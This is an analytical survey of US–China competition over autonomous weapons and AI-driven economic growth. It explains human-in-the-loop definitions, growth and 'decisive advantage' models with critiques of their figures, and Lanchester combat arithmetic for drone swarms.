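# Races between states for technological superiority through autonomous military and economic systems

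## What states are competing for, and what autonomy means

States are competing to build and field machines that fight, plan, do research and produce goods with less and less human direction. The United States and China are the main rivals. Both want the technology, artificial intelligence (AI) above all, because it promises both a more productive economy and a faster, larger military. A government that expects its rival to gain both has a reason to hurry and to give machines work that it would otherwise leave to people. How much work machines are given, and what kind, is harder to specify than the word "autonomous" suggests.

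### Autonomy as delegation

Autonomy is the degree to which a system carries out a task without a person directing or approving each step. A machine can have more autonomy in one task than in another, so calling it "autonomous" is unclear unless the task is specified. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could correct their own flight path after losing the radio signal, but operators still picked the final targets by hand, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

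In a strike on a single vehicle, a sensor finds an object on a road, and then a person or machine identifies it as an enemy missile launcher, decides to attack it, attacks it, and assesses whether the attack worked. With a human in the loop, the machine may find and identify the launcher and later steer the munition on its own, but it can't attack until an operator approves. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless the operator, who is watching, calls it off. The operator's ability to do so depends on how many seconds they have and how many other machines they are monitoring. With a human out of the loop, nobody is watching or able to intervene. People made their choices earlier, when they set the search area, the time limit and the kinds of target. The final assessment matters because a machine that judges its first shot a miss and fires again has made a second decision to attack.

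The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that the White House ordered the department to update in 2026, sets the official American terms. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. Operator-supervised weapons, which pick their own targets but let an operator stop them (a human on the loop), count as autonomous too. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, which roughly matches a human in the loop.

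The line between these categories is fine. A particular formation of four enemy tanks is a specific target group, while a model of tank is not. So a drone sent to attack those four tanks is semi-autonomous, but the same drone is autonomous if it is sent to hunt for any tank of that model in the valley. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a swarm is sent after a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time it arrives. If the swarm then hunts them one at a time, it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers what it is doing.

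Hardware does not determine how autonomously a weapon operates either. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each attack, which is a human in the loop. The drone can reportedly run the whole mission by itself, but design choices and standing orders prevent it from doing so. This capability is not new. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars without an operator choosing each one.

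Standing orders can change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes revised US targeting doctrine that expects a move from humans starting each action to AI starting actions while humans monitor. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice.

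The same three roles apply when an AI agent, software that takes actions on its own towards a goal, buys parts for a factory. The agent finds that a bearing is running low, identifies a supplier, decides on an order, places it and checks the delivery. With a buyer in the loop, the agent drafts each order and the buyer approves it. With the buyer on the loop, the agent places orders itself while the buyer watches a running list and occasionally cancels one. With the buyer out of the loop, the agent places orders and nobody checks them until the invoices arrive. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, imagines a purchasing agent that mistakenly enters thousands of orders for a part instead of one. A buyer who approves every order would probably catch this, and a buyer who only supervises would catch it late. Without either,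 the only protection is a limit set beforehand, such as a maximum number of orders per hour.

Organisations mix these roles according to the stakes. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, rules in force since September 2026 allow the department's programmers to write code with AI, but a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. But giving a person a formal role guarantees little by itself. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have prompted a check, can lead reviewers to approve changes out of habit.

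A decision-support system is software that sorts information and recommends targets or plans for a person to decide on. People often confuse these systems with autonomous weapons, but they fire nothing, and the Department of Defense excludes systems that are not weapons from its directive. An army could therefore automate the finding, identifying and assessing in every strike and still own no autonomous weapon. General AI agents, like the one that buys bearings, are harder to classify. Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for agents that plan, test and execute several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security points out that it is unclear where these agents fall under definitions based on autonomy in the weapon itself.

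### One technology for factories and armies

Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that AI development is a long effort across a whole society, with results that reach both battlefields and factories. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, came out of a government project with a clear end point. AI has both uses because civilian and military jobs involve many of the same tasks. Software that spots a cracked casting on a conveyor belt and software that spots a vehicle under a tree both classify images. Planning deliveries to shops resembles planning deliveries to brigades. Once a company has paid to develop a general model, another copy costs very little, so the commercial market pays for much of what an army would otherwise have to develop alone. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, go further and describe a prospect of AI that matches or exceeds people in nearly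 all economically or militarily significant domains.

A second link is production. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre point to China's "dark factories", which run day and night without human workers. A country that can make cars this way can presumably make drones this way too, and the number of drones a country has matters in war.

Commercial technology does not automatically become military capability. A warehouse robot does not have to cope with radio jamming or decoys, whereas the Department of Defense requires its weapons to work against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The conversion also depends on institutions. Kahl and Mitre think that China's state-mandated civil-military fusion gives it a structural advantage, while American agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the newest models. If they are right, a country could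 lead in civilian AI but trail in its military use.

### Superiority, arms races and the security dilemma

Technological superiority is a lead in technology large enough to change what a state can win in war, bargaining or trade. A model that leads the rankings for three months confers no superiority unless that lead changes what its owner can do to others or get from them. A first-mover advantage is the gain a state gets from having a capability before its rivals do, whether or not the gain lasts. Much of the alarm comes from the belief that it will last. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the prospect of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, will gain an overwhelming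 and enduring advantage. On this account, the expectation is enough to start the race, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

In an arms race, rivals build up their military strength in response to each other, so two countries that buy drones for unrelated wars are not in one. Historians and strategists disagree about whether the term fits AI at all. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the American contest with China is not a race of any sort, or one worth running.

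States can fall into an arms race even if none of them wants a fight. In a security dilemma, what one state does for its own safety makes its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. Suppose a navy fits its ships with autonomous interceptors, purely to stop incoming missiles. Its neighbour's missiles now deter less, so the neighbour builds swarms large enough to overwhelm the interceptors, and the navy may end up in more danger than before.

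Autonomy seems likely to make this worse. A rival would want to know whether a person must approve each attack, but that depends on software and standing orders, as the Altius shows, and satellites that can count launchers cannot detect either. And because the civilian technology also has military uses, a subsidy for factory robots can look like preparation for war to other states, even if its aim is economic.

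### The competitors and their five races

Most of the literature is about the United States and China. American companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build the leading AI models, and China installs more industrial robots than any other country. *The Real AI Race* (Kahl and Mitre, Foreign Affairs, 2025) cites President Trump's order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Other states matter in narrower ways. Russia and Ukraine are testing increasingly autonomous drones against each other, and Israel and Turkey make weapons with similar capabilities. The European Union has concentrated on safety and risk management, while many other governments, in Jackson's reading, worry mainly about digital sovereignty, roughly the ability to avoid depending on foreign AI.

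These states' goal is less obvious than the word "race" implies. Jackson adopts a scheme of five related races, which he calls an "AI pentathlon". He credits the scheme to Kahl and Mitre and to Joel Predd, also of RAND, who all published on it in 2025.

The race to build AGI gets most of the attention. In 2025, Kahl and Mitre judged that the United States had a narrow lead, with the best Chinese models only months behind, and doubted that being first would prove decisive once others had access to similar models. States are also racing to adopt AI across their economies, from hospitals to steel mills. Kahl and Mitre considered the United States strong in software but behind in manufacturing. They also thought that automation helps China cope with an ageing workforce, but that mass unemployment could destabilize the United States.

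States are also competing to dominate the world market for AI, including the chips, data centres and technical standards that other countries build on. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, suggested as a rule of thumb that America is winning if 80 percent of the world uses its technology. China's opportunity is in poorer countries, where it offers subsidised systems that are good enough. The race for military and intelligence uses ranges from sorting intercepted messages to autonomous weapons. Kahl and Mitre say the aim of this race is to team people with machines rather than replace people, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with the doctrine that Bloomberg reported a year later.

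The remaining contest is a race to the bottom, which both sides should avoid. Each would cut corners on safety until AI caused a disaster through misuse, accidental military escalation or loss of control over a very capable system. Kahl and Mitre want the United States and China to cooperate narrowly on preventing this while they compete in other areas.

The five races can conflict with each other. Rushing a model into service helps with adoption but raises the risk of disaster, and export controls that protect a lead in AGI also keep American chips out of part of the world market. The answer to "Who is winning?" therefore depends on which race is meant.

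### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson argues that governments have misjudged how safety fits into this contest. He starts from Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and too fast for anyone to step in. AI agents act quickly, and companies are adding them to power grids and supply chains that already fit Perrow's description. Failures can be costly even without AI. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, at an estimated cost of about $13 billion.

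Jackson reasons that if such accidents become routine, the important measure is a country's benefit from the technology minus its losses from accidents. He builds on RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), in which Jeffrey Ding contrasts a sprint to AGI with a marathon of diffusion, the spread of the technology through an economy. A country that loses the sprint could still win the marathon if its accidents do less damage.

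Jackson draws this as a notional graph, and the arithmetic behind it is short. Say that advanced AI brings each country a benefit *b* per year. The winner of the sprint starts at once and loses *c* per year to accidents and disruption. The runner-up starts *T* years later but is slightly better prepared and loses 5 percent less. After *t* years the winner has accumulated (*b* − *c*)*t*, and the runner-up (*b* − 0.95*c*)(*t* − *T*). The runner-up draws level when

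*t* = *T* (*b* − 0.95*c*) / 0.05*c*

The outcome depends on how close the costs of accidents come to the benefits. If accidents cancel out 90 percent of the benefits, a country that starts two years late catches up in a little over six years. If they cancel out half, it needs 42 years, and if they cancel out a tenth, more than 360. If the costs exceed the benefits by less than about 5 percent, the winner's losses grow every year while the runner-up makes a small profit.

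So a small edge in resilience is very valuable in a bad world but almost worthless in a good one. Jackson says that accidents so far have done fairly little damage and have mostly hurt whoever caused them, which suggests that the present is closer to the good world. He also holds costs constant and sets aside futures in which the first mover gets a massive and durable lead. If the winner can reinvest its early gains so that each year's benefit exceeds the last, the gap may widen instead of closing. The argument seems to support resilience more as insurance than as a way to overtake a rival.

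Treating the ability to manage AI risk as a national advantage gives governments a selfish reason to spend on safety, which the usual picture of a race lacks. Jackson found plans for managing AI risk in American, Chinese and European strategies, but none that treated this ability as an advantage. His remedies include limits on how fast agents may act, manual fallbacks for infrastructure, and ways to shut off one misbehaving system without closing a whole data centre. But a manual fallback mainly protects the country that keeps it and does little to prevent a rival's accident, so Kahl and Mitre's case for cooperation still stands.

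### The kinds of evidence

No one has yet seen how this competition between states ends, so every claim about where it leads rests on partial evidence. Growth models and combat models estimate what happens if machines replace people in production or in battle, and game theory analyzes how rival governments would choose. The results are only as good as the input numbers, and Jackson's 5 percent is a fair example of where such numbers come from. There have been few real races in history, and none were over software that anyone can copy. Strategies and budgets show what governments intend to buy, but not whether it works.

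Researchers can closely observe people and language models in experiments and war games, but these lack the fear and confusion of a real crisis. Combat involves both, but the people who report on it often have an interest in how it is described. For example, after a 2021 United Nations report on the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous, which its manufacturer disputed. Economic data can measure leads that already exist, and negotiation records show what states will accept in writing.

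A state's case for racing depends on whether autonomy brings a net benefit, how rivals will react, and whether people can keep control of the systems they have built. Growth models provide no evidence about control, and combat reports provide little about the net benefit.

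## Growth models of the economic gain from autonomous AI

Jackson's comparison of the sprint's winner and runner-up took the yearly benefit of advanced AI as given. Economists try to estimate that benefit with growth models, which are equations that describe how labour, machines and knowledge produce a country's output over time. The models give governments a clear reason to prefer AI that replaces people to AI that assists them, but it is much less clear from the models how large the gain is or whether the country that gets it first can keep its lead.

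### Why replacing people promises more growth

Buying more machines can't raise incomes forever, because each additional machine adds less than the one before. Long-run growth needs new ideas, and ideas need researchers. Ideas also seem to get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Economists often write this as

*g* = *aR* / *A*^φ

where *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *A* is its current level, *R* is the number of researchers, *a* is their productivity, and φ is a positive number for how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, *A* rises and growth slows towards zero. To keep growth steady, a country has to keep adding researchers. It can do so for decades by moving people out of other jobs, but its population eventually sets a limit.

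AI that assists researchers does not remove this limit. If it makes each researcher 50 percent more productive, the effect is like a one-time 50 percent increase in *R*, after which growth drifts back towards the rate that population allows. AI that does research on its own adds to *R* directly, and a country can run as many copies of it as its computers can support. The extra output pays for more computers, which run more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output again.

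Machines took over a great deal of manufacturing work in the past. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that they always complemented human labour, so a country that stockpiled machines eventually ran short of people to work with them. Human-level AI and dexterous robots could end that shortage. In their review of the research, Trammell and Korinek find that growth rises dramatically if machines can build more machines, even without automated research, while automated research may not have that effect by itself. For a state that wants to grow faster than its rivals, robots may therefore matter as much as having the best AI model.

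### An economy of tools and an economy of agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, puts numbers on the difference. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, compares two extremes. In "Tool World", AI raises the productivity of human researchers by 10 to 90 percent but never works alone. In "Agent World", AI agents also do jobs in production and research by themselves. Output *Y* in the two worlds is

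Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α (*AL*)^(1−α)

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α [*A*(*L* + ω*N*)]^(1−α)

where *K* is physical capital, α is capital's share of output, *L* is the number of human workers, *N* is the number of agents, and ω is how many people's work one agent does, from one to ten. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the country has bought and how many agents each unit can run. The plus sign between *L* and ω*N* makes agents perfect substitutes for people, so a country with enough agents needs no workers.

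Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain values at random. Without AI, the economy grows by 1.8 percent a year. Tool World averages 2.0 percent and Agent World 5.8 percent. The mean gap is 3.8 percentage points and the median 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's output is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's.

These figures seem inconsistent, since an economy that grows at 5.8 percent for 20 years ends up only 2.1 times as large as one that grows at 2.0 percent. The rest of the headline multiple comes from the spread between runs. Sytsma's results table has both the mean and the median for growth but only the mean for output in 2045, and he mentions runs in which Agent World is larger by several orders of magnitude. Among 1,000 runs, a single one with a 1,000-fold difference adds 1 to the average multiple. The median gap in growth implies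 that Agent World typically ends up about 1.7 times as large as Tool World. That would still be a big difference between two otherwise equal rivals, but it is less than half of the headline figure.

Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of runs, by around 0.1 points a year. In these runs, agents need a lot of computing power, the country buys little of it, and the agents are barely better than people. The results depend most on how many agents a unit of hardware can run, then on how much the country invests in computing and how good agents are at research. This gives governments only a tentative reason to focus on chips and data centres, because the number of agents per unit of hardware is one of the least certain inputs, and Sytsma lets it vary a thousandfold.

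Sytsma also finds an apparent threshold. By 2045, Agent World is growing more than 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World in runs where agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, but only marginally faster in runs where they make up less than a quarter. He infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefit, which would be a disadvantage for a government that wants to adopt agents slowly. The inference is weaker than it seems, because the share of agents is a result of each run and he did not vary it separately. Cheap and capable agents lead to both a research workforce made up mostly of agents and fast growth, so the comparison doesn't show what a country would gain by replacing its remaining human researchers.

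Sytsma estimates that if agents could replicate themselves one year sooner, the gain would be worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP, at a discount rate of 8 percent. This is a weaker reason to hurry than it seems, because his method moves the whole economy one year ahead, including its ordinary growth. By the same method, an economy without AI that grows at 1.8 percent would gain almost 20 percent of a year's GDP.

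In the simulations, safety benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on the planner's attitude to risk, would make up for everything given up in Tool World by 2045. If the difference in growth persists after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years. Sytsma considers the lower figures fairly easy to exceed if the danger is a catastrophe. But he models a single economy. A country with a rival bears the full economic loss from waiting and gets only part of the safety, because the rival's AI may still cause the disaster.

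Agents in this model always do what their operators want, and they cause no accidents, unemployment or unrest. In Jackson's terms, Sytsma estimates *b* and sets *c* to zero. His figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the benefit than to a forecast. But growth could be faster still if AI made research much easier, an effect he allows only within a narrow range.

### Whether people remain the weak link

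The plus sign in Agent World is the most contested assumption in this literature. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, replace it with a chain of tasks that all have to get done. Suppose a product needs design and inspection, and output follows

1/*Y* = 1/*D* + 1/*I*

where *D* is the amount of design work and *I* the amount of inspection. With two units of each, output is one. If machines then make design unlimited while people still inspect at the old pace, output rises to two and stops there. If design could substitute for inspection, output would have no limit. The formal difference is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is 0.5 in this example and infinite under perfect substitution. Jones and Tonetti argue that it is well below one, which makes every task that people still do a "weak link".

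Jones and Tonetti find support for their argument in American history. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the US private sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Replacing people therefore drove growth, as Sytsma's argument requires, but only gradually, because the tasks still done by people limited it. When Jones and Tonetti project this pattern forward, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode around 2060. The exact dates deserve little weight, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks businesses automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

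Others expect automation to overcome the weak links sooner. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, the blogger Bayesian Investor notes that growth in their fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent, believing that automation will come earlier than they assume. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors that supply each other with ideas and income. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

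*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to these weak links. But the two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest, since Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines take over the last weak links. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to automate the last few tasks, and historical data can't settle that because no economy has reached that point.

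*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises Pascual Restrepo's model of what would happen once machines can do every task that growth depends on. Labour and computing power then add to each other instead of multiplying each other. People still earn wages, but only as much as it would cost to run a computer that does the same work. Total wages don't fall below their earlier level, but labour's share of the economy shrinks towards zero, and the only jobs reserved for people are ones that growth doesn't depend on.

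Some essential tasks may resist automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues this about physical work. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, people remain necessary however much computing power a country has. If computing power is limited, people also remain necessary when automating the task would take too much of it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points to judgment, because people still have to decide which matrix to invert even though computers do the inversion extremely fast.

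*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the last weak link will be verification, the work of checking what the machines have done. Suppose a person's approval takes 1 percent of the time a job now needs. Even if machines do everything else instantly, the job can get at most 100 times faster. A rival that drops the approval step does not face this limit. The economic pressure to take people out of the loop grows as machines improve, because approval makes up a larger share of the time that remains.

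The check may still be worth keeping. Jones adds that weak links could make the dangers of AI arrive sooner even as they delay its benefits, because someone who breaks one link, such as the financial system, can damage the whole chain. A country that removes its checks to grow faster may also remove protection against this kind of failure.

### When a lead widens by itself

Faster growth makes a country richer, but it brings lasting superiority only if rivals can't catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) adds a second economy to study this. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that widens through its own effects until the follower can no longer catch up, whereas a first-mover advantage may fade.

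Sytsma tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap Δ*x* is the difference in how capable their AI is, the deployment gap Δ*z* is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap Δ*h* is the difference in the chips, data centres and power available to run it. He measures them in logarithms, so zero means parity, and a gap that doubles turns a twofold lead into a fourfold lead and then a sixteenfold one. The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once this has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

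change in Δ*x* = λxΔ*x* + βΔ*z*

change in Δ*z* = ρΔ*x* + λzΔ*z*

change in Δ*h* = μΔ*y* + λhΔ*h*

where Δ*y* is the gap in income per person. The three λ values describe what each gap does if left alone. A negative value means that it shrinks as the follower copies and invests, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. The other letters describe how one gap feeds another. The leader learns from using AI widely (β), better AI spreads further (ρ), and higher income buys more hardware (μ).

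In this model, hardware is scarce when the leader's deployment gap (Δ*z*) exceeds its hardware gap (Δ*h*). The leader learns nothing from software that has no chips to run on, so Δ*h* then replaces Δ*z* in the technology equation. The shortage also slows further deployment.

If λx is negative, the lead can still widen by itself. With plentiful hardware, this happens when βρ is greater than λxλz, meaning that learning and deployment reinforce each other faster than the follower erodes them. With scarce hardware and quick investment, it happens when βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ). The loop then runs from income to hardware to learning and back to income.

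Two of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios show how much depends on hardware. In the "development flywheel", all three λ values are −0.2, β and ρ are 0.9, and μ is 0.1. In the "stable gap", the λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The table applies the two conditions to each scenario and adds the long-run pace that the equations imply.

| Scenario | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
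|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04; gap doubles every year | 0.09 > 0.02; gap doubles every 4.5 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225; gap doubles every 5 years | 0.01 < 0.015; gap halves every 32 years |

Sytsma describes the stable gap as a case of scarce hardware, so the right-hand column applies and the lead shrinks very slowly. With the same numbers and plentiful hardware, the lead would widen, so only the chip shortage protects the follower. The flywheel may start in the left-hand column, but it moves to the right-hand column when deployment soon exceeds the available hardware. The shortage then slows the leader but doesn't stop it, because its higher income lets it buy more hardware than the follower can.

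### How much the simulations can prove

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of this model with values drawn from wide ranges. In about 20 percent, the two economies converge. In about half, the leader becomes at least 100 times as rich per person within 20 years, which would require growing about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. In the remaining runs the lead widens, but after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer. A longer head start makes a hundredfold lead more common but hardly affects how many runs converge. Whether a lead lasts depends much more on the feedback than on the size of the initial lead.

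Of the runs with a hundredfold lead, 96 percent have self-improving AI (a positive λx), which means the leader uses its better AI to build still better AI and so widens the technology gap further. But Sytsma draws λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of all runs have self-improvement from the start. Given his ranges for the other values, a positive λx always satisfies the condition for a widening lead. Most of the divergence in the simulations therefore follows directly from the range he chose for λx.

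This is why the shares of runs are not probabilities. Sytsma's counts imply that roughly 78 percent of the runs with self-improvement end in a hundredfold lead, compared with 5 or 6 percent of those without it. Someone who gives self-improvement a 10 percent chance and accepts all the other ranges should expect a hundredfold lead about 13 percent of the time, instead of 51 percent. Sytsma presents the results as patterns, not forecasts. Under different ranges, self-improvement would still make an extreme lead far more likely, and a lead could still become decisive without it.

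The upper end of the range is based on *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argue that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. If so, AI that improves its own software could overcome diminishing returns. Sytsma takes their estimate that automated research would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This gives 0.53 a year, which he rounds down to 0.5. However, this calculation yields a steady yearly addition to the gap, while λx makes the gap grow in proportion to its size, so a large gap grows much faster under λx.

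The assumption that AI substitutes perfectly for human workers matters here too. Sytsma checks a version in which they are imperfect substitutes and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible, though deployment counts for less while people still do much of the work. But he considers only elasticities of substitution above one. If the elasticity is below one, as Jones and Tonetti argue it is between tasks, the same formula implies that adding agents raises effective labour only up to a limit set by human labour. A lead in deployment would then eventually stop adding to the leader's advantage, and the leader would need a lead in technology to keep pulling away.

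Sytsma also tests what happens if the follower responds only after the leader has become five times as rich per person. The strongest response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research. Depending on how forcefully the follower applies it, this prevents a hundredfold lead in 30 to 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI and in 3 to 12 percent with it. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevents such a lead in 10 to 19 percent of cases without self-improving AI and in under 1 percent with it.

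The contrast partly reflects how strong Sytsma allows the policies to be. Even the most forceful denial lowers λx by just 0.06, which can't make it negative unless it was already close to zero. The figures without self-improvement also rest on only about 80 runs. It's unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income per person would cut the leader off from chips, unless it controls something the leader can't make.

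Acting earlier works better in most of the simulations, although with self-improving AI even early and forceful denial prevents only about a quarter of the hundredfold leads. A follower that believes early action works better has a reason to act before it knows whether the lead will last, and the leader may well see this action as an attack.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could come to dominate the world economy without fighting anyone. He starts from the possibility that AGI makes growth superexponential, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising. His illustration uses the equation

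*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Take two countries, one twice as large as the other, which start by growing at 4 and 2 percent a year. After 20 years the larger one has grown fivefold and the smaller by two-thirds, so the ratio between them has gone from 2 to 6. Four years later it is 26. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would have stayed at 2.

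Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade grow together, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow a leader that has less than half of world output. The United States now produces about a quarter, but Davidson thinks it could pass half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. No country can make everything it needs, least of all advanced chips, so cutting off trade would be costly at first. Davidson expects that a fast-growing leader could recover quickly or separate from its rivals gradually.

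He finds the argument about diffusion harder to answer. A leader has to discover new technology, while a follower can copy it, for example by taking apart a robot it has bought or by training its own models on the outputs of the leader's. AI companies also have strong reasons to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country. In his example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build better robots in German factories, and those robots then build more robots there. In Sytsma's terms, such diffusion would make λx strongly negative.

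If the leader does get far ahead, capturing solar energy in space could make its lead permanent. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the rest before others caught up. This would preserve an existing lead, but it would create a new one only if the first country to arrive could take a larger share of the energy than it had of world output, which Davidson leaves open.

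He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, or more plausibly a bloc of allies, could outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable sales and accept a lower income for a time in exchange for a larger share of the world economy later. A government has no reason to do this if it only wants its citizens to be richer.

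## Combat models of the military gain from autonomous machines

A government has a stronger reason to pay for a lead in AI if it wants military power as well as income. Combat models, which are equations or simulations of how two forces destroy each other, help estimate how much power autonomy would add. They give good reason to think that many cheap machines can beat a few excellent ones, but only under conditions that a competent enemy will try to prevent.

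### Four military arguments for autonomy

Machines can decide faster than people. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, approving one shot at each of 10,000 attacking drones would take about 28 hours of operators' time. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that only AI-enabled defences could counter an attack of that size. Speed also helps an attacker, because the situation has changed by the time the defender responds.

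Autonomy also makes the size of a force depend less on how many trained people it has. When each drone needs its own pilot, an army can expand its drone fleet only as fast as it can train pilots. If one person can supervise ten drones, the same workforce can field ten times as many. *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (Scharre, 2014) lists greater mass among the benefits of swarms, which are groups of machines that coordinate with each other.

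Radio jamming is another argument for autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone is of little use once it loses its link, while one that can recognise a target and steer itself can finish the attack. Ferguson expects cheap chips to put this ability into every drone. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that power is a constraint, since a drone carrying a data-centre chip and a spare battery could run the chip for only about ten seconds. Simple guidance for the last stretch needs far less power, and some cheap drones in Ukraine already have it. A fibre-optic cable also resists jamming and lets a person keep control.

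Finally, machines can replace soldiers who might die. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defense secretary, favoured cheap, expendable systems partly because they "put fewer people in the line of fire" (quoted in Hinote and Ryan 2024). Ferguson adds that a weapon without a crew can be smaller and cheaper and doesn't have to come back. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that autocrats could also rely less on soldiers who might turn against them, because a few loyalists could run robotic units from a central post.

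These arguments support different amounts of autonomy. Remote control is enough to keep soldiers out of danger, and fielding a larger force may only require each person to supervise several machines. The need for speed and the risk of jamming are the stronger reasons to let a machine attack without approval.

### Lanchester's square law

The argument from numbers has the clearest mathematics. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which every unit can aim at the enemy. If *C* crewed units fight *D* drones, their numbers change by

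change in *C* = −*dD*

change in *D* = −*cC*

where *c* and *d* are the quality of each type, meaning how many enemy units one of them destroys per unit of time. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and finds that *cC*² − *dD*² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, only the drones can run out, so the crewed side wins. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to get through.

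Suppose 100 crewed units of quality 1 face drones of quality 0.5. The crewed side has a strength of 1 × 100² = 10,000. If the drone side has 100 operators with one drone each, its strength is 0.5 × 100² = 5,000, and it loses. With two drones per operator, its strength is 0.5 × 200² = 20,000. It wins with about 141 drones left, because its remaining strength is 20,000 − 10,000 = 10,000, and 0.5 × 141² ≈ 10,000. The two sides are equal at √2, or about 1.41, drones per operator. With ten drones per operator, each drone would need only a hundredth of a crewed unit's quality for the drone side to match the crewed side.

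RAND researchers applied Lanchester's square law to aircraft in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). In their example, described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 300 autonomous fighters with a 9-to-1 advantage in quality lose to 950 simpler drones. The law multiplies quality by the square of the number of aircraft, which gives strengths of 810,000 and 902,500, so about 304 drones survive. The researchers took the 9-to-1 ratio from the German Me 262 jet and the American P-51D Mustang of 1945, and they think a quality advantage over a capable enemy can't get much larger. They also estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At those prices, a robotic force three times as large, enough to offset a 9-to-1 advantage in quality, would cost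 about a third less than the force it matches.

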